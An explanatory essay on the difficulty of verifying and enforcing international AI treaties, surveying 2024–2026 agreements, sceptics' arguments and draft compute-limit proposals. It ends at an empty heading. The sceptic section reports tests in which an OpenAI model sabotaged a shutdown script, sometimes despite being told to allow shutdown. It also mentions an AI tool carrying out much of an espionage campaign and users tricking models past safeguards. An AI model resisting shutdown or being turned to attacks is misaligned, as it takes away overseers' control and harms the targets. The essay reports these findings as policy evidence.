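# Why International Treaties on AI Are Hard to Enforce

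## What an AI treaty would do, and what governments have agreed so far

An AI treaty is an agreement between states that restricts how they, and the companies based in them, build or use artificial intelligence. Diplomats have spent 13 years discussing rules for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Discussion of limits on the most capable general-purpose AI systems grew sharply only around 2023. Supporters of such limits have different worries, from a rival state gaining a decisive military advantage to developers losing control of their systems. Critics often share these worries but doubt that limits would work, because they think no one could make a powerful government comply. Whether anyone could enforce an AI treaty is a separate question from whether one is desirable, and it depends as much on how the technology works as on how states behave.

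### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026. Training produces the model's weights, which are the numbers it has learned, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. In 2024, for example, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, so anyone could download its 405 billion numbers, which take up roughly 800 gigabytes and fit on a single external hard drive.

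Compute means the computing work that goes into a model, or the chips that do it. The unit of that work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition. Meta reported that its largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, on up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip performed roughly 400 trillion operations a second in practice, so 16,000 of them performed about 6.4 × 10^18 a second. At that rate, the training run takes about six million seconds, or ten weeks. Proposals to limit AI development mostly target the chips because training a model occupies a large building full of them for weeks or months, while the finished model can be sent as a file.

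Under international law, a treaty binds the states that ratify it. In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, for instance, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. A non-binding declaration, such as the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, creates no legal duty. In that declaration, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that frontier AI could do serious harm.

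Verification is checking whether a party to an agreement is doing what it promised. Under the nuclear treaty, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit civilian reactors and account for the fuel. Enforcement is making a breach do the offender more harm than good, through penalties, countermeasures or the loss of benefits. The UN Security Council attempted enforcement in 2006, when it imposed sanctions on North Korea after the country's first nuclear test. Other governments soon confirmed the test, but the sanctions did not stop North Korea from carrying out at least five more. The distinction matters because a breach that everyone can see may still go unpunished, or the punishment may have little effect.

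### Why an agreement needs willing parties

A national court can order a company to pay a fine and send officers to seize its assets if it refuses, but no world authority can do this to a state. The Security Council can order sanctions or the use of force, but five countries can veto its decisions, including the United States and China, the two that lead in AI. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction. Many treaties also let a party leave after giving notice.

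An agreement between states therefore holds only while each party prefers keeping it to breaking it. Suppose that a breach would bring a government a gain worth G, that the others would discover it with probability p, and that discovery would cost the government L, counting both the penalties and whatever it loses if the agreement falls apart. Breaking the promise pays when

G > p × L.

If the loss from being caught is three times the gain from a breach, the other parties need a better than one-in-three chance of catching the breach to deter it. Verification raises the chance of detection and enforcement raises the loss, while a large first-mover payoff (what a country or company gains by reaching a capability before its rivals) raises the gain. This calculation also assumes that punishment comes before the breach makes the government too strong to punish. A government that expects to escape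 punishment this way can treat the loss as close to zero, however strict the treaty's wording.

The same reasoning explains why some agreements need no policing. A government will comply out of self-interest if it would gain little by cheating, or if it would lose a lot should the others stop complying. Much of what governments have agreed about AI is of this kind and demands little of them.

### What exists in December 2026

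Six instruments or initiatives matter most, and only the first of them is a treaty.

| Instrument | Does it bind? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (September 2024) | Yes, but only once in force, and it lacks the ratifications | National oversight bodies; parties report to a joint conference | Negotiation between the parties |
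| US-China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | No | No one | Nothing specified |
| Trump-Xi understanding on military AI (November 2026) | No; no joint text known | No one | Nothing specified |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (9 November 2026) | No | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | Nothing specified |
| Geneva decision on autonomous weapons (21 November 2026) | Undecided; experts have yet to draft the rules | Undecided | Undecided |
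| UN Secretary-General's call for a global framework (23 November 2026) | No; it is a request to governments | Independent overseers, if governments agree | Undecided |

#### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. It opened its convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China or Russia. Only the European Union had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026.

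Under the text that the Council of Europe (2024) adopted, the convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council member states. The European Union's ratification counts toward the five, but the EU is not a member state, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from members. Even if all four came in December 2026, the convention would not enter into force before April 2027.

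Parties to the convention agree to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, they must give people whose rights an AI system significantly affects a way to complain, and seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine, where the context calls for it. The exemptions matter more for limits on AI development. Article 3 excludes national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention would therefore usually not cover a company's new frontier model until its release, and it would not cover an army's targeting system at any stage.

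Parties also have considerable freedom in how they treat private companies. Each declares whether it will apply the convention's principles to them directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The European Union declared that it would apply the principles to companies through its AI Act, so any fine on a company in Europe would come from EU law, not the treaty. The convention's closest thing to a prohibition is a requirement that each party assess for itself whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

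Each party also oversees its own compliance, through one or more bodies that must be independent and have adequate powers. It reports to a conference of the parties within two years and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations and help to settle disputes, which the parties resolve by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. There are no international inspectors or penalties, and a party can leave on about three months' notice. This may be enough for a human rights convention among broadly like-minded states, since a government that signs mostly promises to regulate its own territory in a way it already favours. The same design would put little pressure on a state that wanted to cheat.

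#### The dialogue and the incident channel

The United States and China held their first government-level meeting on AI on 14 May 2024, but it produced no decisions or joint statement (China-US Focus, 2024). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). They agreed to call the technology super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for it. They also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. Both sides issued statements, and *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that they agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

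Some observers likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who had worked on the channel in talks before the summit, said the two sides also expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. He gave no start date for the channel and did not explain how officials would handle alerts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A week later, officials had still not told the public who would staff it or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds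 Remain Unclear* (2026).

Such a channel can still help with accidents. If an AI system built in one country began attacking networks in the other, a prompt call might stop the second government from mistaking an accident for an act of war. But the channel cannot verify compliance, because it depends on the government with the problem choosing to call. A government that had broken a promise would have the least reason to call, and its silence would look the same as having nothing to report.

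#### The Shenzhen understanding

Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, around the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. Bessent gave the broadcaster CNBC more detail the next day, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, and he counted the agreement among the trip's main achievements.

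The understanding is broader than the one Joe Biden and Xi reached in Lima in November 2024, which covered only human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also vague, and by late November neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The words "major" and "involved" are both open to wide interpretation. An officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is arguably involved, and an outsider would struggle to learn whether he had read the list, or whether there was an officer at all. The promise covers how armed forces use AI in operations and does not limit the models that either country may train.

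Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

#### Paris, Geneva and the United Nations

November's other initiatives involve more countries but require less of them, at least for now. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing of models "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The pledge cannot do much to restrain a race between the two leading AI states, because it is not binding and neither state signed it, but the shared alerts may still help the signatories.

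On 21 November, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text. The Science Diplomat, in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), reported that the conference did not decide whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. If the talks succeed, they could produce the first AI-specific arms treaty, but it would again cover a class of weapons, not the general-purpose models that might one day run them.

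Two days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The other instruments mostly lack independent oversight. Only governments can create it, and one of the two whose consent matters most has already objected to global rules.

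### What Washington and Beijing say they want

American officials accept dialogue on AI but oppose global governance of it. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, supported dialogue with China in a public statement after the September summit, but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control". Stan quotes both remarks and notes that Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Trump told APEC leaders in Shenzhen that he opposes global regulation of superintelligence, according to *Trump looks forward to 'historic' trilateral meeting with Xi, Putin* (2026).

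When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent took a similar view in the interview in which he described the understanding on military AI, calling the lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Four days before the interview, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Washington wants warnings about accidents and some shared practice in testing, while keeping its lead over China.

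Beijing speaks more warmly about cooperation but less specifically about what it would involve. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of Xi's White House summit with Trump was one page long. Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026) (roughly, "AI should stay under human control") reported that Xi told Trump the two largest AI powers have a responsibility to keep the technology under human control. The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reported that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to make good use of their AI dialogue and to work together to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

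It is hard to tell from this what China would accept. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that in earlier talks Chinese officials saw the AI dialogue largely as one part of building a steadier relationship, much like past talks on climate, while American officials treated it as a matter of national security and technology governance. A commentary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) criticizes Beijing for not setting out a clear public agenda for the renewed dialogue, which leaves the United States to shape much of it. A government could make a general commitment to human control whether it wanted a strict treaty or no treaty at all. Neither government offers in these statements to let foreign inspectors into a laboratory or data centre.

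Governments have so far agreed to talk, to notify each other and to uphold principles. They have not agreed to any limit on AI development that outsiders would inspect, and treaties that would impose one are still only proposals. Even if the present agreements last, that would not prove that a stricter one could. A government would gain little by refusing what the present agreements require, so G is small, and they can hold even though p and L are close to zero. A cap on training frontier models would require each party to give up something it believes its rival wants.

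## The case that AI treaties cannot be enforced

Sceptics begin with that rivalry, and their general argument long predates frontier models. In *House of Cards*, the strategist Colin Gray (1992) examined the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the nuclear arms talks that began in 1969, and concluded that arms control had never worked because it could not work. He described an "arms control paradox" in which the more two countries are inclined to fight each other, the less willing they are to accept serious limits on their weapons. He argued that agreements are therefore possible only between friends, where they are unimportant. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, gives the present-day example of the United States, which neither wants nor needs an arms treaty with Britain or France. It might want one with Russia or China, but he thinks both are arming to displace it,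 so neither will accept a limit that matters.

Hostility makes a limit on weapons more valuable, but it also raises the gain from breaking it, the G of the earlier formula.

Gray thought that political relations between rivals decide what arms control can achieve, as Payne (2020) explains in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arm Control*. Gray's opponents hoped that negotiating over weapons would itself make rivals less hostile. American efforts to steer Soviet nuclear forces towards what Washington considered a stable balance mostly failed until the Soviet Union collapsed, and Payne thinks the talks contributed little or nothing to the collapse. Trachtenberg's main example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which both sides gave up nationwide missile defences. American officials expected that Moscow would see no need for a large offensive force if the United States was undefended.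 But the biggest Soviet build-up of missiles able to destroy American weapons came after the treaty.

### The argument applied to AI

Two recent texts apply this kind of thinking to AI. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) builds directly on Gray. Michaela Dodge studies arms control at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They disclose in a note that Claude 4.7, an Anthropic model, wrote most of the article's middle section, on the current state of AI, and that they edited it. *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Gray. Keegan McBride is a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Adam Thierer works on technology policy at the R Street Institute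 in Washington. Their combined argument has five steps.

#### 1. AI is a general capability, and no one can count it

Arms treaties usually set numerical limits. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, and inspectors could visit missile bases to check. Dodge and Hochberg argue that AI offers nothing comparable to count. They accuse the United States and China of a "category error" for treating AI as a class of weapons in the AI plans each published in July 2025. In their view, AI is a general-purpose capability, and countries compete over the chip time, model weights, engineers and electricity that go into it. They do not believe inspectors could enforce a ceiling on any of these.

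McBride and Thierer contrast AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear treaties had the clear aim of stopping the weapons from spreading, and monitoring was feasible because the parts were often scarce, very expensive or too big to move easily. Training a leading AI model also takes a great deal of money, talent and compute, but they say this is changing rapidly.

McBride and Thierer also see a problem of definition. Agreements on AI safety tend to call for models that are "safe" or "aligned" with human values, but no one can show that a government has broken such a promise unless the parties have agreed on what it means. They cite research which found that people within most countries disagree about what an aligned model looks like, and they expect far more disagreement between countries with different political systems.

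#### 2. The same model does civilian and hostile work

Even if the parties agreed to forbid certain uses, inspecting a model would not show whether they had complied, because its weights are the same file whatever the user asks for. Dodge and Hochberg point out that one model can produce a legal brief, a batch of phishing emails and a protein design in a single day, with "no inspectable change in inventory". By contrast, to make a bomb from uranium, a country has to enrich it well beyond what most power reactors need, and inspectors can measure that.

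People who make this case cite Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, a commercial programming tool, for espionage. The tool carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign on its own. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government bodies, and broke into roughly four. Five months later, Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers could use the same list of flaws that defenders need to make repairs.

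To tell the two apart, an inspector would have to look inside the companies. McBride and Thierer think this would often require deep access to models, training data and proprietary code, which countries and companies are very unlikely to give because so much money is at stake, as well as national security. Even the first government AI safety institutes, dealing with companies in friendly countries, had trouble getting early access to new models. Dodge and Hochberg do not expect software safeguards to make up for the lack of access, since users can fairly easily trick every leading model into ignoring them.

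#### 3. States that consider AI essential will not stop

These gaps would matter less if governments had little interest in cheating. Dodge and Hochberg believe that no country can remain a great power, economically or militarily, without its own cutting-edge AI. They put the chance that any treaty would really limit advanced work in autocracies at "essentially zero". They also argue that the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one, so a government that stopped advanced work would give up its defence. It would also give up growth, because the same technology drives the civilian economy. For these reasons, they consider AI even less promising for a treaty than the weapons Gray studied.

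McBride and Thierer say much the same about incentives. They argue that a country that does not develop its own AI risks becoming irrelevant, and that governments break their legal commitments when their security or prosperity is under threat. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) had already called bans and pauses futile because many countries would never agree to give up capabilities that their adversaries were developing.

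Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that American power did far more to limit the spread of nuclear weapons than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which supporters of an AI treaty often cite as a model. There were five recognised nuclear powers when the treaty was ratified, and four more countries have acquired the bomb since. According to the article, most American allies held back because they trusted the United States to defend them. It argues that Washington cannot offer a similar guarantee for AI, because cyberattacks are already constant and no sensible leader would give up advanced cyber tools in the hope that someone else would punish an attacker.

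#### 4. Courts bind the United States, and nothing comparable binds China

The first three steps could apply to any pair of rivals, but the fourth is specific to the United States and China. Once a treaty's limits become American law, a company that ignores them risks fines and lawsuits, and an employee may tell the press. Dodge and Hochberg argue that Chinese leaders can therefore rely on American companies to mostly obey, while the Communist Party makes sure that Chinese companies do not. They cite German rearmament under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet cheating during the Cold War as precedents. McBride and Thierer write that global safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". They also worry that limits on what models can do may limit what people can say or learn with them, and that other governments might press the United States to give up some constitutional protections,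 including free speech, for the sake of an agreement.

Detecting violations might not do much to enforce a treaty. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026), a study of the past century of arms control, argues that democracies are slow to accuse a country of breaking a treaty and slower to punish it. A government that has presented a treaty as a success has to tell voters they are less safe than it promised. It may then have to ask for more military spending, while supporters of the treaty accuse it of wrecking the agreement. An American administration also cannot commit the next one to a particular punishment. A government that expects all this may cheat even if it is likely to be caught.

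#### 5. So the treaty slows only the side that obeys

Suppose American laboratories are eight months ahead of Chinese ones and both countries agree to pause for a year. If the Americans stop and the Chinese secretly carry on at their old pace, China will end the year four months ahead.

Dodge and Hochberg think Beijing favours international rules because it intends to cheat and because it knows it is behind, both in the most capable models and in the chips that run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg see the proposal as a way for China to write the rules, delay the leader in AI and gain access to its technology.

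Sceptics see a warning in Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower announced in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. Some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. The sceptics conclude that such a framework cannot restrain a country determined to build weapons, and may help it by spreading the technology.

They also argue that a country that keeps to a limit may come to understand the restricted systems less well than a rival that cheats, because it does less work on them. Trachtenberg adds that the damage can begin before anyone signs, because the United States tends to delay or cancel the programmes it is negotiating about.

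### What the sceptics would do instead

Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny AI capability to China and its allies as broadly as it can. Much of what a country needs to build advanced AI, including the best chips and the machines that make them, comes from the United States and its allies. A treaty would depend on China restraining itself, whereas export controls only require the United States to restrain its own companies and press its allies to do the same. The proposed controls would cover China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and would extend from chips to software, skilled staff and computing rented over the internet. Dodge and Hochberg admit that buyers evade existing controls through smuggling and rented chips, and they want much stricter policing. They cite estimates that put the half-life of the West's advantage at five to ten years, and think good policy could make it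 ten. They also want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible.

Hochberg and Gomez (2024), in *AI is for Allies*, had set out a detailed version of this programme. It has seven parts.

| Target | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Models | No access for adversaries to models trained in the past 5 years, whether through export, online services or open release |
| People | AI engineers need a licence before they work for Chinese, Iranian or Russian firms, wherever they live |
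| Chips and networking equipment | No exports to adversaries until the product has been on the market for 10 years |
| Chip factories | Intel, TSMC and Samsung may not make chips for adversaries; manufacturing processes stay off limits for 10 years |
| Tools, materials and spare parts | No exports for at least 10 years after release, and ideally 20 |
| Imports | Western businesses may not buy chips or circuit boards from adversaries |
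| Security | AI companies must defend themselves against foreign hackers and spies, with independent testing |

The limits on models are based on age because, as Hochberg and Gomez argue, developers can game any test of capability. A country caught reselling chips to an adversary would lose its own access to them, so no country could stay neutral and trade with both sides. China could still build its own chip industry, but Hochberg and Gomez estimate that this would cost it trillions of dollars. They also reject the compromise of letting Chinese companies rent computing in Western data centres, where Washington could cut them off in a crisis. They expect adversaries to use any shared technology for weapons first.

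McBride and Thierer's proposal is much simpler. They want the United States to keep its lead through innovation and refuse formally binding limits on its AI industry. They think dialogue on AI safety is wise. In an earlier study, Thierer said such dialogue might involve constant communication between governments, developers and professional bodies, as well as informal norms, which lawyers call soft law. He also said that the United States should make sure it has the same capabilities as its adversaries. The nonbinding US-China incident channel fits this approach, but a cap on training would not.

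### How dangerous the sceptics think AI is

The two texts disagree most about how dangerous AI is. McBride and Thierer cite research suggesting that fears about AI's effect on democracy are overblown and that AI is unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. They emphasise AI's benefits to science, health care and national defence. On this view, a binding treaty would be a mistake even if every country complied with it, because it would hold back a useful technology to prevent harms they consider unlikely.

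Dodge and Hochberg, writing 18 months later, take the danger seriously. Besides Mythos Preview, they cite tests by Palisade Research, which studies whether AI systems resist control. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in seven runs. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that controlling the spread of the most advanced systems is extremely important, and that any attempt must treat the models as possible agents. Hochberg and Gomez had likened advanced models to the nuclear weapons of the 1950s.

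This helps to explain why their remedies differ. Denial on the scale that Hochberg and Gomez propose would heavily restrict American companies as well as foreign ones. Companies would face strict liability if their models reached an adversary, and Meta could not have published Llama's weights. McBride and Thierer want few new restrictions of any kind on American AI. Dodge and Hochberg do not think that greater danger makes a treaty more likely to hold. The more powerful AI becomes, the more a government could gain by secretly continuing to build it, and the more the United States would lose by being the only one to stop.

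## The case that a treaty on chips and data centres can be enforced

Supporters of a strict treaty propose counting chips in response to the complaint that no one can count AI. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, so a treaty could limit the computing used for training and, at least in principle, leave the software unregulated.

AI chips meet most of the conditions that McBride and Thierer said made nuclear monitoring feasible. They are expensive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so the 16,000 that Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model would have cost about $500 million. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, only a few companies can design the chips, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a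 few can manufacture them, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. A single chip is easy to smuggle, but most are in giant data centres that each use as much electricity as a power plant produces.

A limit on training also avoids the dual-use problem. An inspector would not have to work out whether a model will write legal briefs or phishing emails, because the limit applies to the computing used to train the model, whatever its use. If American inspectors could check Chinese data centres themselves, Washington would not have to trust Chinese courts to restrain Chinese companies.

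Dodge and Hochberg's export controls depend on the same small group of suppliers as a treaty would, but they aim to keep chips away from China, while supporters of a treaty want to see what China does with its chips. A treaty would require China's cooperation, especially because Washington does not control Huawei or SMIC, but it could let Americans look inside Chinese data centres, which export controls cannot do.

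### A draft treaty that would halt frontier training

Scher and his three co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI. They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction. They want to stop anyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades. Their November 2025 proposal includes the full text of an example treaty and a commentary on each article.

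Under Article I, each party promises not to build superintelligence or allow anything that materially advances towards it. No one knows which training run would produce superintelligence, so Article II presumes that any unauthorised run above the treaty's limits is an attempt to build it. An accuser would have to prove the size of the run but not its purpose.

Article III would put the United States and China in charge through an Executive Council that could later admit other members. A technical body would handle the daily work, including chip tracking and the review of training plans. The council would make decisions only by consensus, and either country could veto the technical body. This would protect each country from the other, but it could leave the rules out of date. If someone found a much more efficient way to train models, the head of the technical body could lower the limits at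 once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

Taiwan is a difficult case because it produces most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it says it is bound by the treaty's principles and lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities.

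Article IV sets the limits on training. The last column of the table shows how long a run would take on 16 H100 chips if each performed 400 trillion operations a second, as Meta's did.

| Size of run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to 18 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | 18 days to 5 years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | More than 5 years |
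| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited | More than 6 months |

The draft treaty lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s, or their equivalent, without monitoring. Larger groups of chips would have to go into facilities that inspectors can watch. Someone with 16 chips would need about five years to reach the main limit on training, which Scher and colleagues consider too slow to be practical. The same chips could pass the limit for improving an existing model in about six months, so the safety margin there is smaller.

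Before starting a run in the middle range, a developer would have to submit its training code, its data and a FLOP estimate. American and Chinese inspectors on site would each have to approve the run in writing. So an American company would need a Chinese official's signature to train a fairly modest model, and vice versa. McBride and Thierer doubt that countries would ever grant such access. But the draft forbids inspectors to take away data or storage devices, and it allows exceptions, even above the main limit, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

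Companies already train models that exceed the limits. Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times as much computing as the main limit allows, and DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, about four times as much. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because no one knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. As a precedent, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Gray drew the opposite lesson from the same treaty. Scher and colleagues accept that such a precedent shows only that governments can agree to a rule, not that the rule will work.

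#### Why the draft also restricts research

The draft also covers software, because better methods can make up for fewer chips. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take only 10^22, and its developer would not need approval. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

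Article VIII would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues call this controversial and normally a bad idea, but see no alternative. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, so governments could keep track of them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. This is much less certain than counting chips, because a researcher's good idea may leave no evidence comparable to a data centre's sales records and electricity bills.

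#### Costs and a staged start

Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty has several drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, and the United States its lead. Inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. A government could also abuse the power to track chips and researchers, though they think an unrestricted race carries a greater risk of tyranny. Because the draft lets countries keep their existing chips, a country that openly abandoned the treaty might build superintelligence before others could react. Dismantling chips and chip factories might delay such a country by a decade or more, but the rest of the world would also lose the AI it already uses.

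They also accept that neither Washington nor Beijing is worried enough to sign. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the limits as political support grows. Past arms control developed this way, but the approach conflicts with their warning that chips will be harder to trace the longer governments wait.

The treaty would eventually have to cover every country able to build advanced AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China paused too, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They propose export controls against countries that stay out, and sanctions or stronger measures against anyone who tries to build superintelligence.

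Supporters of a treaty answer the sceptics' argument about incentives by saying that superintelligence is not worth having. If whoever builds it first is likely to die along with everyone else, cheating is against a government's own interests, and a government that understood this would comply. This argument works only if leaders on both sides believe the danger is real. A government that thought it could control superintelligence would still see an enormous gain in building it secretly.

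### Plan A

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, sets out a deal that slows AI development but doesn't stop it for decades. Plan A, published on 9 July 2026, is a year-by-year story that the group calls a recommendation to governments, not a prediction. In the story, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030, but the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, which delays it until 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, said that development should take "maybe a decade or so", not a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

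The deal begins with a count of the chips. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author wrote some of the Plan A text, describes how this would work. The two governments instruct chip factories to supply only licensed customers and send auditors to make sure they comply. The governments also trace existing chips through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project expects this to locate 98.5 per cent of them. The chips then go to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors can inspect what the other is doing.

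The monitoring equipment does not exist yet, and Astral Codex Ten says it would take one or two years to prepare. The cost seems manageable. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) summarises an interview in which Kokotajlo put the initial hardware at less than $10 billion and the added cost for each new data centre at 0.1 to 1 per cent. Each country would still regulate its own companies. The deal would start with the United States and China and later include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain.

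Plan A takes the opposite approach to research from the Scher draft. Companies would publish how they train their frontier models, including the designs and safety techniques, while data centres that only serve customers could keep their work private. Rodriguez and Cox report that this would speed up safety research, and it would let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. A hidden project could also use the published methods, but Kokotajlo answers that it would have too few chips to keep pace with the open projects.

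From the early 2030s, the two governments set a shared limit on AI capabilities and raise it together. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI roughly matches the most brilliant people. Companies keep these systems in guarded data centres and use them to work out how to make more advanced AI safe. Around 2040, if the researchers are confident of the results, governments give AI the final say over a few critical matters, such as the launch of nuclear weapons, and development towards superintelligence restarts. Astral Codex Ten adds that the restart comes so soon mainly for the sake of the story, and that the world should wait until 2100 if safety requires it.

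The earlier stages are meant to be temporary, because the deal would probably not survive indefinitely. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. A country that had hidden 1.5 per cent of its chips might also reach a dangerous level of AI by itself, though the AI Futures Project calculates that this would take more than a decade. And as chips and methods improve, a university's computers may eventually do what takes a giant data centre today. If the deal collapsed before then, each side could destroy the other's new chips by using built-in kill switches or by striking data centres placed in third countries.

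The shared ceiling may be harder to enforce than the Scher draft's limits. Inspectors can calculate the FLOP in a training run beforehand, but Scher and colleagues say that no one can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. Two rival governments would have to agree repeatedly, for years, on how to test capability and when to raise the ceiling.

Plan A also assumes a good deal about politics. In its story, the United States makes only wise choices, while other countries pursue their own interests, including by cheating. It still presents China's agreement as plausible, because China shares some of the American worries about AI and, being behind, would benefit from a treaty that kept the two countries level. Dodge and Hochberg see that benefit to China as a reason for Washington to refuse. In a later article, *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project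 suggested that it may be better to begin with American regulation and then extend it abroad, partly because this would slow China down as well.

### The request from AI company employees

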